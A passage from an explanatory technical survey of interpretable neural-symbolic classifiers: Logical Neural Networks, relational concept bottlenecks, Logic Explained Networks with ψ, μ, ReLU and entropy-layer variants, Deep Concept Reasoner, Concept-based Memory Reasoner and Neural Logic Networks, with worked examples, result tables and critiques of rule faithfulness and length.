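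For relations, each neuron has a table with a row for every combination of objects that its variables can stand for. "For all" takes the minimum over the objects, and "there is" takes the maximum. Such a network could easily represent the grandparent rule, but the tables can become large. "*x* is a parent of *u* and *u* is a parent of *y*" has three variables, so 100 people could require a million rows. Taking the maximum over *u* reduces the table to 10,000 rows.

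The original Logical Neural Network could not express that two names refer to the same object. Evans and Blanco (2023), in *Extending Logical Neural Networks Using First-Order Theories*, add equality by supplying its laws as ordinary formulas, such as "everything equals itself" and "equal things have the same properties". In their example, Aggie is a dog and "Fruton" is another name for Aggie, and the task is to derive that Fruton is a dog. They also show how to do without functions such as "the father of". "The father of Bart is bald" becomes "there is an *x* who is Bart's father, and *x* is bald". They note that inference in a Logical Neural Network is guaranteed to settle on an answer for propositional formulas, but not for the more expressive first-order ones.

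A Logical Neural Network needs no extraction step, because each neuron already represents part of a known formula. This is less helpful for discovering rules, since a user normally starts by supplying a set of formulas, though Riegel and colleagues mention reading learned rules from the trained weights.

Relational concept bottleneck models are more closely related to LENs, and several of the same researchers developed them. The user supplies a template listing which atoms may bear on the answer. For grandparents, it lists parent(*x*, *u*) and parent(*u*, *y*). The model fills in the template with every available person as *u*, makes one prediction for each, and keeps the highest. If the people are Abe, Homer, Bart and Lisa, the model makes four predictions about whether Abe is Bart's grandparent, and only the one with Homer as *u* should be high. Taking the maximum amounts to "there is a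 *u*", as in a Logical Neural Network. An ordinary concept bottleneck model is the special case in which every predicate takes one argument and there is no extra variable.

Barbiero and colleagues tested these models in 2023 on two small image tasks. One was to judge from pictures of hand signs whether a player wins at rock-paper-scissors. The other was to judge whether each disk in a Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes, is in a proper position. The scores measure how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for perfection:

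| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, linear | 54.7 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, with learned rules | 64.5 | 54.6 |
| All ground atoms as inputs | 50.7 | 82.9 |
| Relational bottleneck, linear | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| Relational bottleneck, with learned rules | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The ordinary models had little chance because they process one hand or one disk at a time, and the answer depends on the other hands or disks. The Hanoi column is clearer evidence that relations matter, because the two linear models differ by 49 points. In rock-paper-scissors, the relational linear model also fails. Winning depends on a combination of signs that a weighted sum can't capture, so a good score there requires more than relations.

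A model that took all the ground atoms as inputs worked passably for a tower of three disks. On four larger data sets, including citation networks of scientific papers, it did not finish training in the time available. It also failed on towers with an extra disk, because its number of inputs was fixed. The relational models, trained on three disks, still scored about 85 on towers of seven.

The ordinary models would still have performed poorly with better concept scores. Barbiero and colleagues added so much noise to the images that the models got about half the concepts wrong, then supplied the correct values. After this correction, every relational model reached 100 on the Hanoi task, while the best ordinary model reached 60.

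The learned rules come from a Deep Concept Reasoner, a network that selects which concepts to include in the rule for each input and which of them to negate. Some of its rules are sensible. For places, it learned that if *x* is located in *u* and *u* is located in *y*, then *x* is located in *y*. In rock-paper-scissors, it learned that a player showing paper wins if there is a player showing rock. But one of the two published Hanoi rules requires both that disk *v* is larger than disk *u*₂ and that *u*₂ is larger than *v*, which is impossible. Barbiero and colleagues present the rules as matching the known truth, and most do, but a score of 100 evidently doesn't guarantee that every rule makes sense when read literally.

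The paper acknowledges that the method scales poorly to very large domains and that somebody has to write the template in advance. For grandparents, the template already contains most of the answer, including the person in the middle, so the model only has to learn which of the listed atoms matter.

More recent papers also go beyond separate concepts, but the relations in them are not always between objects. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes earlier bottlenecks for treating concepts in isolation and for being tied to their training task. It proposes adapting existing vision-language models, which process images and text together, so that each answer depends on a stated rationale. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for asking questions about classifiers, has two-place predicates, but they compare partial descriptions of an input.

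*ReCBM* (2026) learns relations between concepts. On CUB, its strongest ones include "yellow forehead → bill shorter than head", with a weight of 0.919, and the rule that a bird can't be both small and medium-sized, with a weight of 0.987. These relations may well help a model correct its concept scores. Both predicates in each rule apply to the same bird, so the rules need only one variable, like those of a LEN, whereas a rule about a bird and its mate would need two.

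## What keeps the formulas short enough to read?

In a truth table with a column for each of *k* concepts, every clause has *k* literals, and 2ᵏ different clauses are possible. Ciravegna and colleagues treat the length of the clauses and the number of clauses as two problems. Clauses are long when there are many concepts, and there are many clauses when the members of a class differ a lot.

Removing columns helps with both, but the formula can still be long. To express "an odd number of these four concepts are true", DNF needs eight clauses of four literals each, and Quine–McCluskey can't merge any of them. For nine concepts, the same statement takes 256 clauses.

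Barbiero and colleagues therefore limit the number of clauses as well. They rank the clauses by how many inputs each one covers, then add them to the formula in that order as long as this improves its accuracy on a validation set (data kept aside for such choices). Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, also mention an exhaustive search for the most accurate set of clauses. With 20 clauses, an exhaustive search has to try about a million sets, compared with 20 steps for the ranked list.

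The harder part is getting a network to depend on few concepts in the first place.

### Shrinking weights, then cutting them

A network ignores a concept completely only if every weight leading out of it is zero, which ordinary training rarely achieves. L1 regularization encourages it by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ |*w*|

The sum runs over the weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 2.02 to 2.01, so a weight that contributes nothing to classification keeps shrinking until it is close to zero. If the penalty used squared weights instead, the first reduction would lower it less than a hundredth as much as the second, and small weights would tend to remain.

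Pruning then deletes the connections with the smallest weights. This works best before training ends, because the remaining weights need to adjust. In an example that Ciravegna and colleagues published with their software, a network learns XOR from four inputs, two of them irrelevant. Halfway through training, the program prunes two inputs. Validation accuracy drops from 93% to 78% in the next round, then climbs to about 98%, and the extracted formula correctly expresses XOR.

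In their 2021 paper, Ciravegna and colleagues describe three designs that differ in what they prune, and rate each one:

| Design | What it prunes | Capacity to learn | Quality of explanations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | inputs to every neuron | low | low | very high |
| μ network | input concepts only | high | very high | high |
| ReLU network | a simplified copy, for one input at a time | very high | high | low |

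"Interpretability" here means how much of the network's inside has a logical reading.

### The ψ network

In a ψ network, every neuron has its own rule because every unit is a sigmoid, which maps any weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training applies a strong L1 penalty to every layer. Halfway through training, the program prunes each neuron's weakest connections until only a fixed number remain, usually between 2 and 9.

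Short rules for individual neurons can still combine into a long rule for the class. Barbiero and colleagues used ψ networks with two hidden layers and, for the hospital data, three inputs per neuron. The output then depends on three units, each of those on three more, and each of those on three concepts, so the merged formula can mention up to 27 concepts. The ψ network's formulas averaged 97 terms on the task of telling even digits from odd ones, which has only ten concepts.

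Merging also accumulates rounding errors, as Ciravegna and colleagues note in their 2023 overview. Suppose a neuron outputs "true" when the scores of two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, add up to more than 1.5. Its rule is *h*₁ ∧ *h*₂. If both units score 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the neuron outputs "false", but both scores round to "true", so the rule gives "true". Each further layer can add another such mismatch.

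The ψ network also loses accuracy as a classifier, because a neuron with three or four inputs can't compute much. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (*PyTorch, Explain!*, 2021) attribute its weak performance to this "extreme pruning strategy".

### The μ network

The μ network does not require a rule for every neuron. It applies L1 regularization and pruning only to the weights from the concepts to the first hidden layer. Later layers can be as densely connected as in an ordinary network and can use any kind of unit.

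To decide which concepts to keep, Ciravegna and colleagues compute the length of the vector of weights leading out of each concept (the square root of the sum of their squares). They divide these lengths by the largest one and prune every concept whose result is below 0.5. If the lengths are 2, 1.2 and 0.2, the rescaled values are 1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the third concept is pruned. This rule always keeps at least one concept but sets no upper limit. If 30 concepts have weight vectors of similar length, all 30 stay. A user who needs a limit can instead keep a fixed number of the highest-ranked concepts.

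All the classes in such a network share one selection of concepts, which is a serious drawback for classifying birds. A yellow forehead identifies the yellow-headed blackbird but is useless for telling two albatrosses apart, so a network for 200 species would have to keep nearly every concept that mattered to any of them. Ciravegna and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small separate network for each class, which they acknowledge requires a bigger architecture than a standard network.

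### The ReLU network

The ReLU network leaves all the trained connections in place and prunes only a temporary simplification. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any one input, some of the units are therefore switched off, and the rest merely pass on a weighted sum. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so for that input the whole network reduces to

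*f*(*c*) = σ(*Ŵc* + *b̂*),

where σ is the sigmoid, and the weights *Ŵ* and the constant *b̂* depend on which units are on.

A small network for XOR shows how this works. It has two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *c*₁ − *c*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *c*₂ − *c*₁)

*f* = σ(10*h*₁ + 10*h*₂ − 5)

For the input (0.9, 0.2), only *h*₁ is on, and the network reduces to σ(10*c*₁ − 10*c*₂ − 5), which is σ(2), or about 0.88. For (0.1, 0.8), only *h*₂ is on. The score is again about 0.88, but the weights on *c*₁ and *c*₂ have changed sign, to −10 and 10.

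The μ network's pruning rule also applies to these weights. Here both concepts are equally important, so both stay. A third concept with a weight of 1 for this input would have a rescaled value of 0.1, and the clause would leave it out.

The network never changes, so it keeps its full accuracy. But the weights describe it only for inputs that switch on the same units, and the selected concepts may change from one input to the next. The clause for one photograph of a species may mention the crown and wings, while the clause for another may mention the bill and tail. Joining such clauses with OR makes a long formula, and Ciravegna and colleagues see a serious risk that a clause drawn from one input will not apply to the whole class. A mild L1 penalty on all layers is meant to make the network use the same connections for similar inputs.

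### The entropy layer

Barbiero and colleagues proposed the entropy layer in 2021 to replace the first layer of an otherwise ordinary network. It selects concepts separately for each class, as a set of μ networks does, but within a single network. The layer has one "head" per class, each with its own weights, and the heads can share the layers that follow.

For one class, the layer works as follows.

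1. The relevance γⱼ of concept *j* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights leading out of it (their L1 norm). Weights of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3 give a relevance of 2.
2. A softmax turns the relevances into shares that add up to 1:

   αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

One concept's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. The user chooses the temperature, τ. A low τ gives nearly everything to the most relevant concept, and a high τ makes the shares almost equal. Dividing each share by the largest one gives α̃ⱼ, so the most relevant concept always has α̃ = 1. The layer multiplies each concept score by its α̃ⱼ and then computes weighted sums of the results, as any linear layer does. A concept keeps its column in the truth table only if its α̃ⱼ is at least 0.5.

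The rescaling in step 3 prevents the scores from becoming vanishingly small when there are many concepts and each has a tiny share.

Suppose three concepts have relevances of 2, 1 and 0.2:

| Relevance γ | Share α at τ = 0.5 | Rescaled α̃ at τ = 0.5 | Share α at τ = 2 | Rescaled α̃ at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

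At τ = 0.5, only the first concept reaches 0.5, so only that concept can appear in the formula. At τ = 2, the second concept also reaches 0.5 and can appear too.

There is a quicker way to see which concepts will survive. The denominators cancel in step 3, which leaves

α̃ⱼ = exp(−(γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ),

where γₘₐₓ is the highest relevance. This is at least 0.5 when γⱼ is within τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the highest relevance. The permitted gap is 0.35 at τ = 0.5 and 1.39 at τ = 2. At τ = 5, which Barbiero and colleagues used for two of their four data sets, it is 3.47, and all three concepts in the example would survive.

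A concept that loses its column in the truth table can still affect the network. At τ = 2, the third concept is missing from the formula, but the network still receives its score multiplied by 0.41. If that is enough to change a prediction, the formula can't explain the change. The mismatch disappears only if training pushes the factors of the unwanted concepts close to zero.

That is the purpose of the entropy term in the loss. The entropy of the shares is

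*H*(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ.

It is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. For the three concepts above, it is 0.47 at τ = 0.5 and 1.03 at τ = 2, and the highest possible value is 1.10. The network minimizes

cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ *H*(αⁱ),

where the sum runs over the classes. (The two terms have similar names but different jobs: cross-entropy penalizes wrong answers, and *H* penalizes spreading relevance over many concepts.)

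Raising λ, which should shorten the formulas, didn't do so reliably in a test on the democracy data with λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and τ between 4 and 6. At τ = 5, raising λ tenfold at each step gave average lengths of 2.5, 1.6, 3.3 and 2.0 terms. Barbiero and colleagues describe the effects as minor. Their main experiment on the same data averaged 3.1 terms, although its listed settings match those of the run that averaged 1.6, so chance differences between runs may be as large as any effect of λ in this range.

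One reason may be that the network can lower the entropy just by increasing its weights, without changing the relative relevance of the concepts. The softmax depends only on γ/τ, so doubling every relevance γ has the same effect on the shares as halving τ.

### Why not simply use L1?

An L1 penalty on the relevances would be simpler and would also favour small ones, but it depends only on their total. The penalty is the same for one concept with a relevance of 3 as for three concepts with a relevance of 1 each, although the first case gives a much shorter formula. At τ = 0.5, the entropy is about 0.03 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

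Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on a toy problem with four true-or-false features and four classes. The classes are *y*, the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂; *z*, the OR of *x*₃ and *x*₄; and their negations, ¬*y* and ¬*z*. The researchers trained three networks until each fitted all eight training examples.

The first network had ordinary layers and an L1 penalty. Training removed some connections, but it was unclear from the weights which features mattered for which class. The second network had an entropy layer and an L1 penalty. Its α̃ values were easier to read, but the value of *x*₃ for class *y* was about 0.99, even though *y* doesn't depend on *x*₃. The third network had an entropy layer and the entropy penalty. It discarded the unneeded features, and its formulas matched the true ones.

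In Barbiero and colleagues' experiment, *x*₃ is correlated with the class *y*. In both examples where *x*₃ is true, *y* is false, while *y* is true in two of the other six. A network could use *x*₃ as a clue, although *x*₁ and *x*₂ already determine *y*. The experiment therefore shows the entropy penalty removing a redundant feature, although Barbiero and colleagues conclude that L1 does too little to suppress features uncorrelated with the class. Removing redundant features is arguably more useful than removing uncorrelated ones, since bird attributes overlap a great deal. But the experiment tests only one small problem and uses the same λ for both penalties, and a larger λ might have helped L1.

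### Is nine terms a sensible limit?

In a chart of their results, Barbiero and colleagues mark about nine terms as the most that laypeople can handle. The formulas from their entropy networks averaged between three and four terms on the hospital, democracy and bird data, well below that limit. The recommendation of 2 to 9 inputs for each neuron of a ψ network is based on the same psychological limit.

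Both papers cite three works on memory. Nine is the top of the range given in the title of George Miller's 1956 paper, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for a lower limit of about four, and Ma, Husain and Bays questioned in 2014 whether memory has a fixed number of places at all.

More importantly, this research is mainly about how much people can keep in mind for a short time. A formula stays on the page, so a doctor can check its conditions against a patient's record one by one. Miller also stressed that people group items into larger units. An experienced birder may take in "yellow forehead ∧ black primary colour" as one familiar picture, while two unfamiliar codes from a hospital database have to be looked up separately. The research makes it plausible that people remember short rules better than long ones, but it doesn't establish a limit of nine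 terms for reading. To find a limit, researchers would have to give people formulas of different lengths and count their mistakes in applying them. None of the six measures Barbiero and colleagues use involves a reader.

The even-or-odd digit task is a good example of how little a count of terms can reveal. Its concepts are the ten digits, "zero" to "nine". The entropy network's formula for "even" has 50 terms, in five clauses like this one:

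zero ∧ ¬one ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬four ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬six ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬eight ∧ ¬nine

The formula is more than five times the supposed limit, but anyone who sees the pattern can summarize it as "exactly one digit is present, and it is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8". Quine–McCluskey can't shorten the formula, because any two clauses differ in two literals.

One of the μ networks produced a much shorter formula for the same class:

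even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine

The two formulas always agree for a clearly recognized digit. But if the concept predictor recognizes no digit, perhaps because the image is blank, the short formula is true and the long one is false. The short formula is safe only if every image contains a digit, and that assumption isn't part of the formula.

The hospital data show another cost of brevity. From 90 features, the entropy network produced these two rules:

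recovers ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

does not recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day 1)

Each rule has only three terms and is easy to read. But an elderly patient with none of the three illnesses, whose fluids on the first day were not in the normal range, satisfies both rules. A younger patient with liver disease and no cancer satisfies neither. This can happen because each head selects concepts for its own class, and the loss does not require each patient to satisfy exactly one formula.

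## Does the network explain itself or another model?

The two hospital rules above describe a network that Barbiero and colleagues trained on patients' actual outcomes. If a hospital already uses another model to predict deaths, a LEN can supply rules for that model too. The formulas would look the same, but they would be evidence about the hospital's model.

### One loss, two targets

In the inherent variant, the LEN is the classifier.

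1. Collect inputs with their true labels *y*, such as 1 for "died" and 0 for "survived".
2. Train the LEN on the labels, with the penalties that keep formulas short.
3. Extract a formula for each class.
4. Use the LEN to classify new patients, and offer the formula as the reason.

In the post hoc variant, a black box already does the classifying. Call its score *b*. (Ciravegna and colleagues write *g*, but they use the same letter for the concept predictor.)

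1. Run the black box on the available inputs and record its scores.
2. Train the LEN with *b* in place of *y*, so that it minimizes −Σ [*b* log *f* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *f*)].
3. Extract a formula from the LEN, exactly as before.
4. Keep using the black box to classify, and offer the LEN's formula as its reason.

The second list needs no true labels, so the LEN can learn from records whose outcome nobody knows.

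The two targets pull in different directions whenever the black box is wrong. Take a patient who died (*y* = 1) but to whom the black box gave a risk of only 0.2:

| LEN's score *f* | Loss against the true label | Loss against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

Training on labels favours 0.9, and training on the black box favours 0.2. The lowest possible loss in the second column for this patient is 0.50. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates another, so it should copy the mistake. If it corrected the black box's errors, its formula would hide them from the user.

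So in the inherent variant, "dies ↔ φ" is evidence about the LEN and, to the extent that the LEN is accurate, about patients. Ciravegna and colleagues write that such a network's explanations "will perfectly match the classifier predictions". This overstates what their method guarantees, because rounding the scores, dropping rare clauses and leaving out weak concepts can each make the formula's predictions differ from the LEN's.

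In the post hoc variant, the LEN can also disagree with the black box. If the formula disagrees with the LEN on 5% of inputs and the LEN disagrees with the black box on 10%, the formula disagrees with the black box on between 5% and 15%, depending on how much those two sets of inputs overlap.

Even if a LEN's formula agrees with the black box on all the available data, the two models may rely on different concepts. For example, if every patient on a ventilator in the records is also sedated, the black box might rely on the ventilator and the LEN on the sedation. The formula would match every record but fail for a patient who is ventilated but awake. This risk is lower when a LEN explains its own predictions, because the formula mentions only concepts to which that LEN gives weight.

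Barbiero and colleagues call their entropy network "explainable by design" because they constrain its architecture and training, whereas a post hoc method changes neither. The distinction is real but less sharp than the label suggests, because a LEN's formula is also produced after training, from a truth table, and the LEN doesn't use the formula when it classifies a patient.

### Three ways to connect a LEN to data

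In the end-to-end arrangement, the data already consist of named properties, which the LEN takes directly as input. For the hospital records, Ciravegna and colleagues removed the free-text notes and divided blood pressure into five named ranges, from very low to very high. For gene activity, they suggest comparing each measurement with a control group. Someone has to choose such cut-offs, but the formula then covers the whole path from the record to the prediction. Only one of their six experiments uses a LEN to explain a black box, and it uses this arrangement. The black box and the LEN receive the same 90 features, and the task is to predict whether a patient will survive for 28 days after admission to intensive care.

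Photographs need the concept-bottleneck arrangement. In the bird experiment, the concept predictor *g* is an image-recognition network called ResNet10. Written out in full, the formula for a class is

∀*x*: class(*g*(*x*)) ↔ φ(*g*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the photograph, but every predicate in φ applies to *g*(*x*), the list of concept scores. If *g* gives "yellow forehead" a score of 0.93, that score can be used in the formula, but the formula can't explain why *g* assigned it. The step from pixels to concepts remains as opaque as in any other image classifier.

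In the digit task, ResNet10 (*g*) recognizes the digit, and the LEN then classifies it as odd or even. The LEN therefore inherently explains only the step from digit to parity, and its rule that one, three, five, seven and nine are odd is already familiar to readers. The difficult part is recognizing a scrawled 7, which happens inside *g*. If *g* mistook the 7 for a 1, the LEN would still correctly output "odd", but its explanation would be that the digit is a one. This explanation would be faithful to the LEN but false of the image.

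In the cascading arrangement, several LENs follow one another, as in the two-step model of democracies described earlier. A person can correct an intermediate index and see how the final answer changes. The democracy data need no black box because they are already named indicators. A cascade for photographs would still need a concept predictor before the first LEN.

For the post hoc variant, Ciravegna and colleagues require the black box's inputs and outputs to correspond to categories that people understand. An ordinary image classifier doesn't meet this condition. One could run a concept predictor beside the classifier and train a LEN to predict the classifier's outputs from the concepts. But the classifier might rely on something not on the concept list, such as the water behind a seabird, and the formula would then include whichever listed concepts tend to occur with water in place of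 the water itself.

### Earlier methods for extracting rules

Ciravegna and colleagues compare LENs with three older post hoc methods. LORE (2018) makes many altered copies of one input, classifies them with the black box, and trains a small decision tree on the results. The input's path through the tree is the explanation, and neighbouring branches show what would have to change for a different classification. Anchors (2018) also alters the input, but instead of training a tree, it builds candidate rules one condition at a time and uses most of its queries on the promising ones.

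Starting at the output, DeepRED (2016) trains decision trees that describe each neuron in terms of the layer before it, then merges their rules into one formula over the inputs. The ψ network's layer-by-layer merging is very similar, but training prunes a ψ network to few connections, whereas DeepRED is applied to an existing network as it is.

Like LORE and Anchors, a post hoc LEN needs only the black box's outputs, not its weights. It also gives a formula for a whole class, as DeepRED does. It learns the black box's behaviour only from the available records, whereas LORE and Anchors also query the black box on inputs outside those records.

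### Should anyone explain a black box after the fact?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining a black box with a second model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, and one that matches less often is wrong about some decisions. If an explanation agrees with a medical model 90% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 patients get an account that doesn't fit the model's decision about them, and neither they nor their doctors can tell which patients those are. Rudin also disputed that accuracy requires opacity, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful features.

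Ciravegna and colleagues cite this line of work and accept part of it. They recommend the inherent variant when a transparent classifier matters most and some loss of accuracy is acceptable, and the post hoc variant when accuracy is crucial and an approximate explanation will do. They reply to Rudin that interpretable models may miss complex relationships, so the best results on hard problems may require a black box and a second model that explains it and gains the user's trust.

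The appeal to trust is weak, because people can also trust a readable explanation that is wrong. The strength of the appeal to accuracy depends on the data. The hospital data form a table of named features, which is the kind of data Rudin had in mind. If the LEN closely imitates the black box on these data, the hospital might as well use the LEN instead. The appeal to accuracy is stronger for photographs. In the 2020 bird tests described earlier, every bottleneck model misclassified more species than the ordinary network did.

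Surrogates still have a more modest use despite Rudin's objection. An inspector who has to examine a vendor's model can't replace it with a better one, but can treat a formula such as the wolf rule as a hypothesis about specific mistakes the model makes. The inspector can then check the hypothesis against the model's answers to test cases.

### Letting the rule make the prediction

In a stricter kind of inherent explanation, the rule itself computes the answer, so there is no gap between formula and classifier. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) proposed one such model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. The relational models above borrow it for their learned rules.

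It starts from concept embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers for one concept, such as (2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …) for "yellow". It holds more information than a single score, and classifiers that use embeddings tend to be more accurate, but no individual number in the list means anything to a reader. The Deep Concept Reasoner therefore uses embeddings only to write a rule. For each class, one small network decides whether each concept is relevant, and another decides whether it appears plainly or negated. The model then evaluates the finished rule on the ordinary concept scores:

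*ŷ* = minᵢ max(1 − *r*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ).

Here *r*ᵢ is the relevance of concept *i*, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the truth of its literal: the score itself, or 1 minus the score if the concept is negated. The paper's example is a banana. With scores a little short of certainty, it goes like this:

| Concept | Score | Relevance *r* | Role | Literal *ℓ* | max(1 − *r*, *ℓ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.7 | 0 | negated | 0.3 | 1 |
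| round | 0.2 | 1 | negated | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| yellow | 0.9 | 1 | plain | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rule is "¬round ∧ yellow", and the prediction is the smallest value in the last column, 0.8. An irrelevant concept always contributes 1, so it can't affect the minimum.

In their 2023 experiments, Barbiero and colleagues trained the model to add two handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. It was right 97.4% of the time. Four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The relevances in a trained model may fall between 0 and 1, so the rule shown to readers is rounded. On the tasks the researchers checked, the rounded rule gave a different answer in at most 0.02% of cases.

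The drawback is that the model generates a new rule for every input, so nobody can read its rules before it goes into use. Joining all the rules from the training data with OR gives an overview of a class, but according to the paper, this overview may not match the model's exact reasoning. The two networks that generate the rule are also black boxes, so the model gives no explanation of why it produced that rule.

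*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first of these problems with a fixed set of rules. Its model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, learns a limited number of rules, each an AND of literals. For a new input, a neural selector reads the raw data and gives each rule a probability. The model evaluates every rule on the concept scores and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. If the selector gives 0.9 to "yellow ∧ ¬round" and 0.1 to "yellow ∧ soft", then with the banana's scores the first rule evaluates to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.63, or about 0.71.

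Since the rulebook is finite, a program can check it before anyone uses the model. For a data set of celebrity faces, Debot and colleagues confirmed that the model can never call a person both bald and wavy-haired, because every usable rule for wavy hair contains "¬bald". The guarantee holds whichever rule the selector picks, but it covers only the predicted concept "bald", and the concept predictor may misjudge whether the person in the photograph is bald.

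The team, which included four of the Deep Concept Reasoner's designers, compared the two models in 2024:

| Model | Faces | Birds | Restaurant reviews | Digit sums, two concepts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Bottleneck with decision tree | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 | 77.6 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 92.2 |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 | 94.7 |

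The bird column measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. Even the black box reached only 64, so that column is weak evidence. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers, and in those the newer model beats the black box or comes within four points of it. The Deep Concept Reasoner did much worse on faces and reviews than its 2023 results suggest, though the tests differed. In 2024, all the concept-based models received rounded concept scores, which prevents the scores from carrying extra information.

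How does the memory model do so well when concepts are missing? In the last column, the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. A decision tree that sees only the remaining concepts has lost information it needs, but the selector still sees the pixels. Debot and colleagues prove that this gives the model as much power as an unrestricted neural network. Three rules are enough:

- a rule with no conditions, which is always true;
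- a rule that requires every concept to be true;
- a rule that requires every concept to be false.

To answer "yes", the selector picks the first rule. To answer "no", it picks whichever of the other two is false for the input. The rule still formally computes the prediction, but it doesn't explain the answer, because the selector has already determined it.

Debot and colleagues discourage this by rewarding rules that resemble the examples they apply to. When the right answer is "yes", each concept multiplies the reward by 1 if the rule matches its value, 0.5 if the rule omits it, and 0 if the rule contradicts it. For a soft, yellow, elongated banana, "¬round ∧ yellow" gets 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, while the rule with no conditions gets 0.5³ = 0.125. Adding "soft" would raise the reward to 1 for this banana but reduce it to 0 for every hard one, so a rule that covers both soft and hard bananas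 omits "soft".

The selector gets no such reward when the right answer is "no". It can choose any rule that happens to be false, so the user learns little about why the fruit isn't a banana. The researchers leave explanations of negative answers to future work. They also count it as a strength that accuracy on faces stayed high as they removed more concepts. This result is also worrying, because the less the concepts contain, the more of the decision must come from the selector, which has no readable form.

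*CLMN* (2025) describes a language model built on similar parts, with one network for the role of each concept and another for its relevance. The model does not rely on its rules to classify text. The paper argues that a classifier based on the rules alone would perform badly because it would not make full use of the text's features.

Neural Logic Networks have no selector and no rule-writing network. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, build them from a layer of AND neurons followed by a layer of OR neurons, so the network has the shape of a DNF formula from the start. Each weight into an AND neuron lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means that the concept must be present, −1 that it must be absent, and 0 that it doesn't matter. A concept with score *c* and weight *A* multiplies the neuron's output by

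1 − *A*(1 − *c*) if *A* is positive, and 1 − |*A*|*c* if *A* is negative.

Training might leave a neuron with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", which is hard to interpret. Afterwards, a program goes through the weights one at a time, tries 0 and the nearer of 1 and −1 for each, and keeps whichever gives the lower loss. The result might be weights of 1, −1 and 0, which mean "ball ∧ ¬green". The network also learns its own cut-offs for numerical features, so nobody has to choose ranges for blood pressure.

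Perreault and colleagues tested it on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task was to tell whether X had won. The network classified every board correctly with exactly eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal. A rival system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, also got every board right but used an average of 314 rules and then added them up with weights. On less tidy data, the order reversed. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, with 100 for perfection:

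| Data set | Neural Logic Network | Rule-based Representation Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Adult incomes | 65.4 | 80.3 |
| Which way a balance tips | 57.5 | 73.9 |

The balance task requires comparing weight times distance on the two sides. To express that with ANDs and ORs, a network would have to list all 625 cases. Fixing the weights one by one is also slow, and different training runs can produce different rules. One network with perfect scores on tic-tac-toe replaced the rules for the diagonals with "X wins if there is no O on this diagonal", which presumably works because the games in the data are already over.

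For the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues merged five networks and selected four rules that together classify all 400 patients correctly. One of the rules classifies patients as having chronic kidney disease on the basis of diabetes alone. The researchers warn that the data set is small and that perfect classification doesn't prove the rules exact. The diabetes rule is a fully accurate account of the classifier, since it is what the classifier computes, but a clinic that adopted it would diagnose chronic kidney disease in every patient with diabetes, and most people with diabetes don't have it.

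## How accurate, faithful and stable are the rules in tests?

A LEN doesn't classify with its formula, unlike a Neural Logic Network, whose rules are the classifier. Only a test can therefore show how closely a LEN and its formula agree. Ciravegna et al. and Barbiero et al. both published such tests in 2021. The two papers were written by mostly the same people and report largely the same scores for rival methods.

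### Four tasks and two rivals

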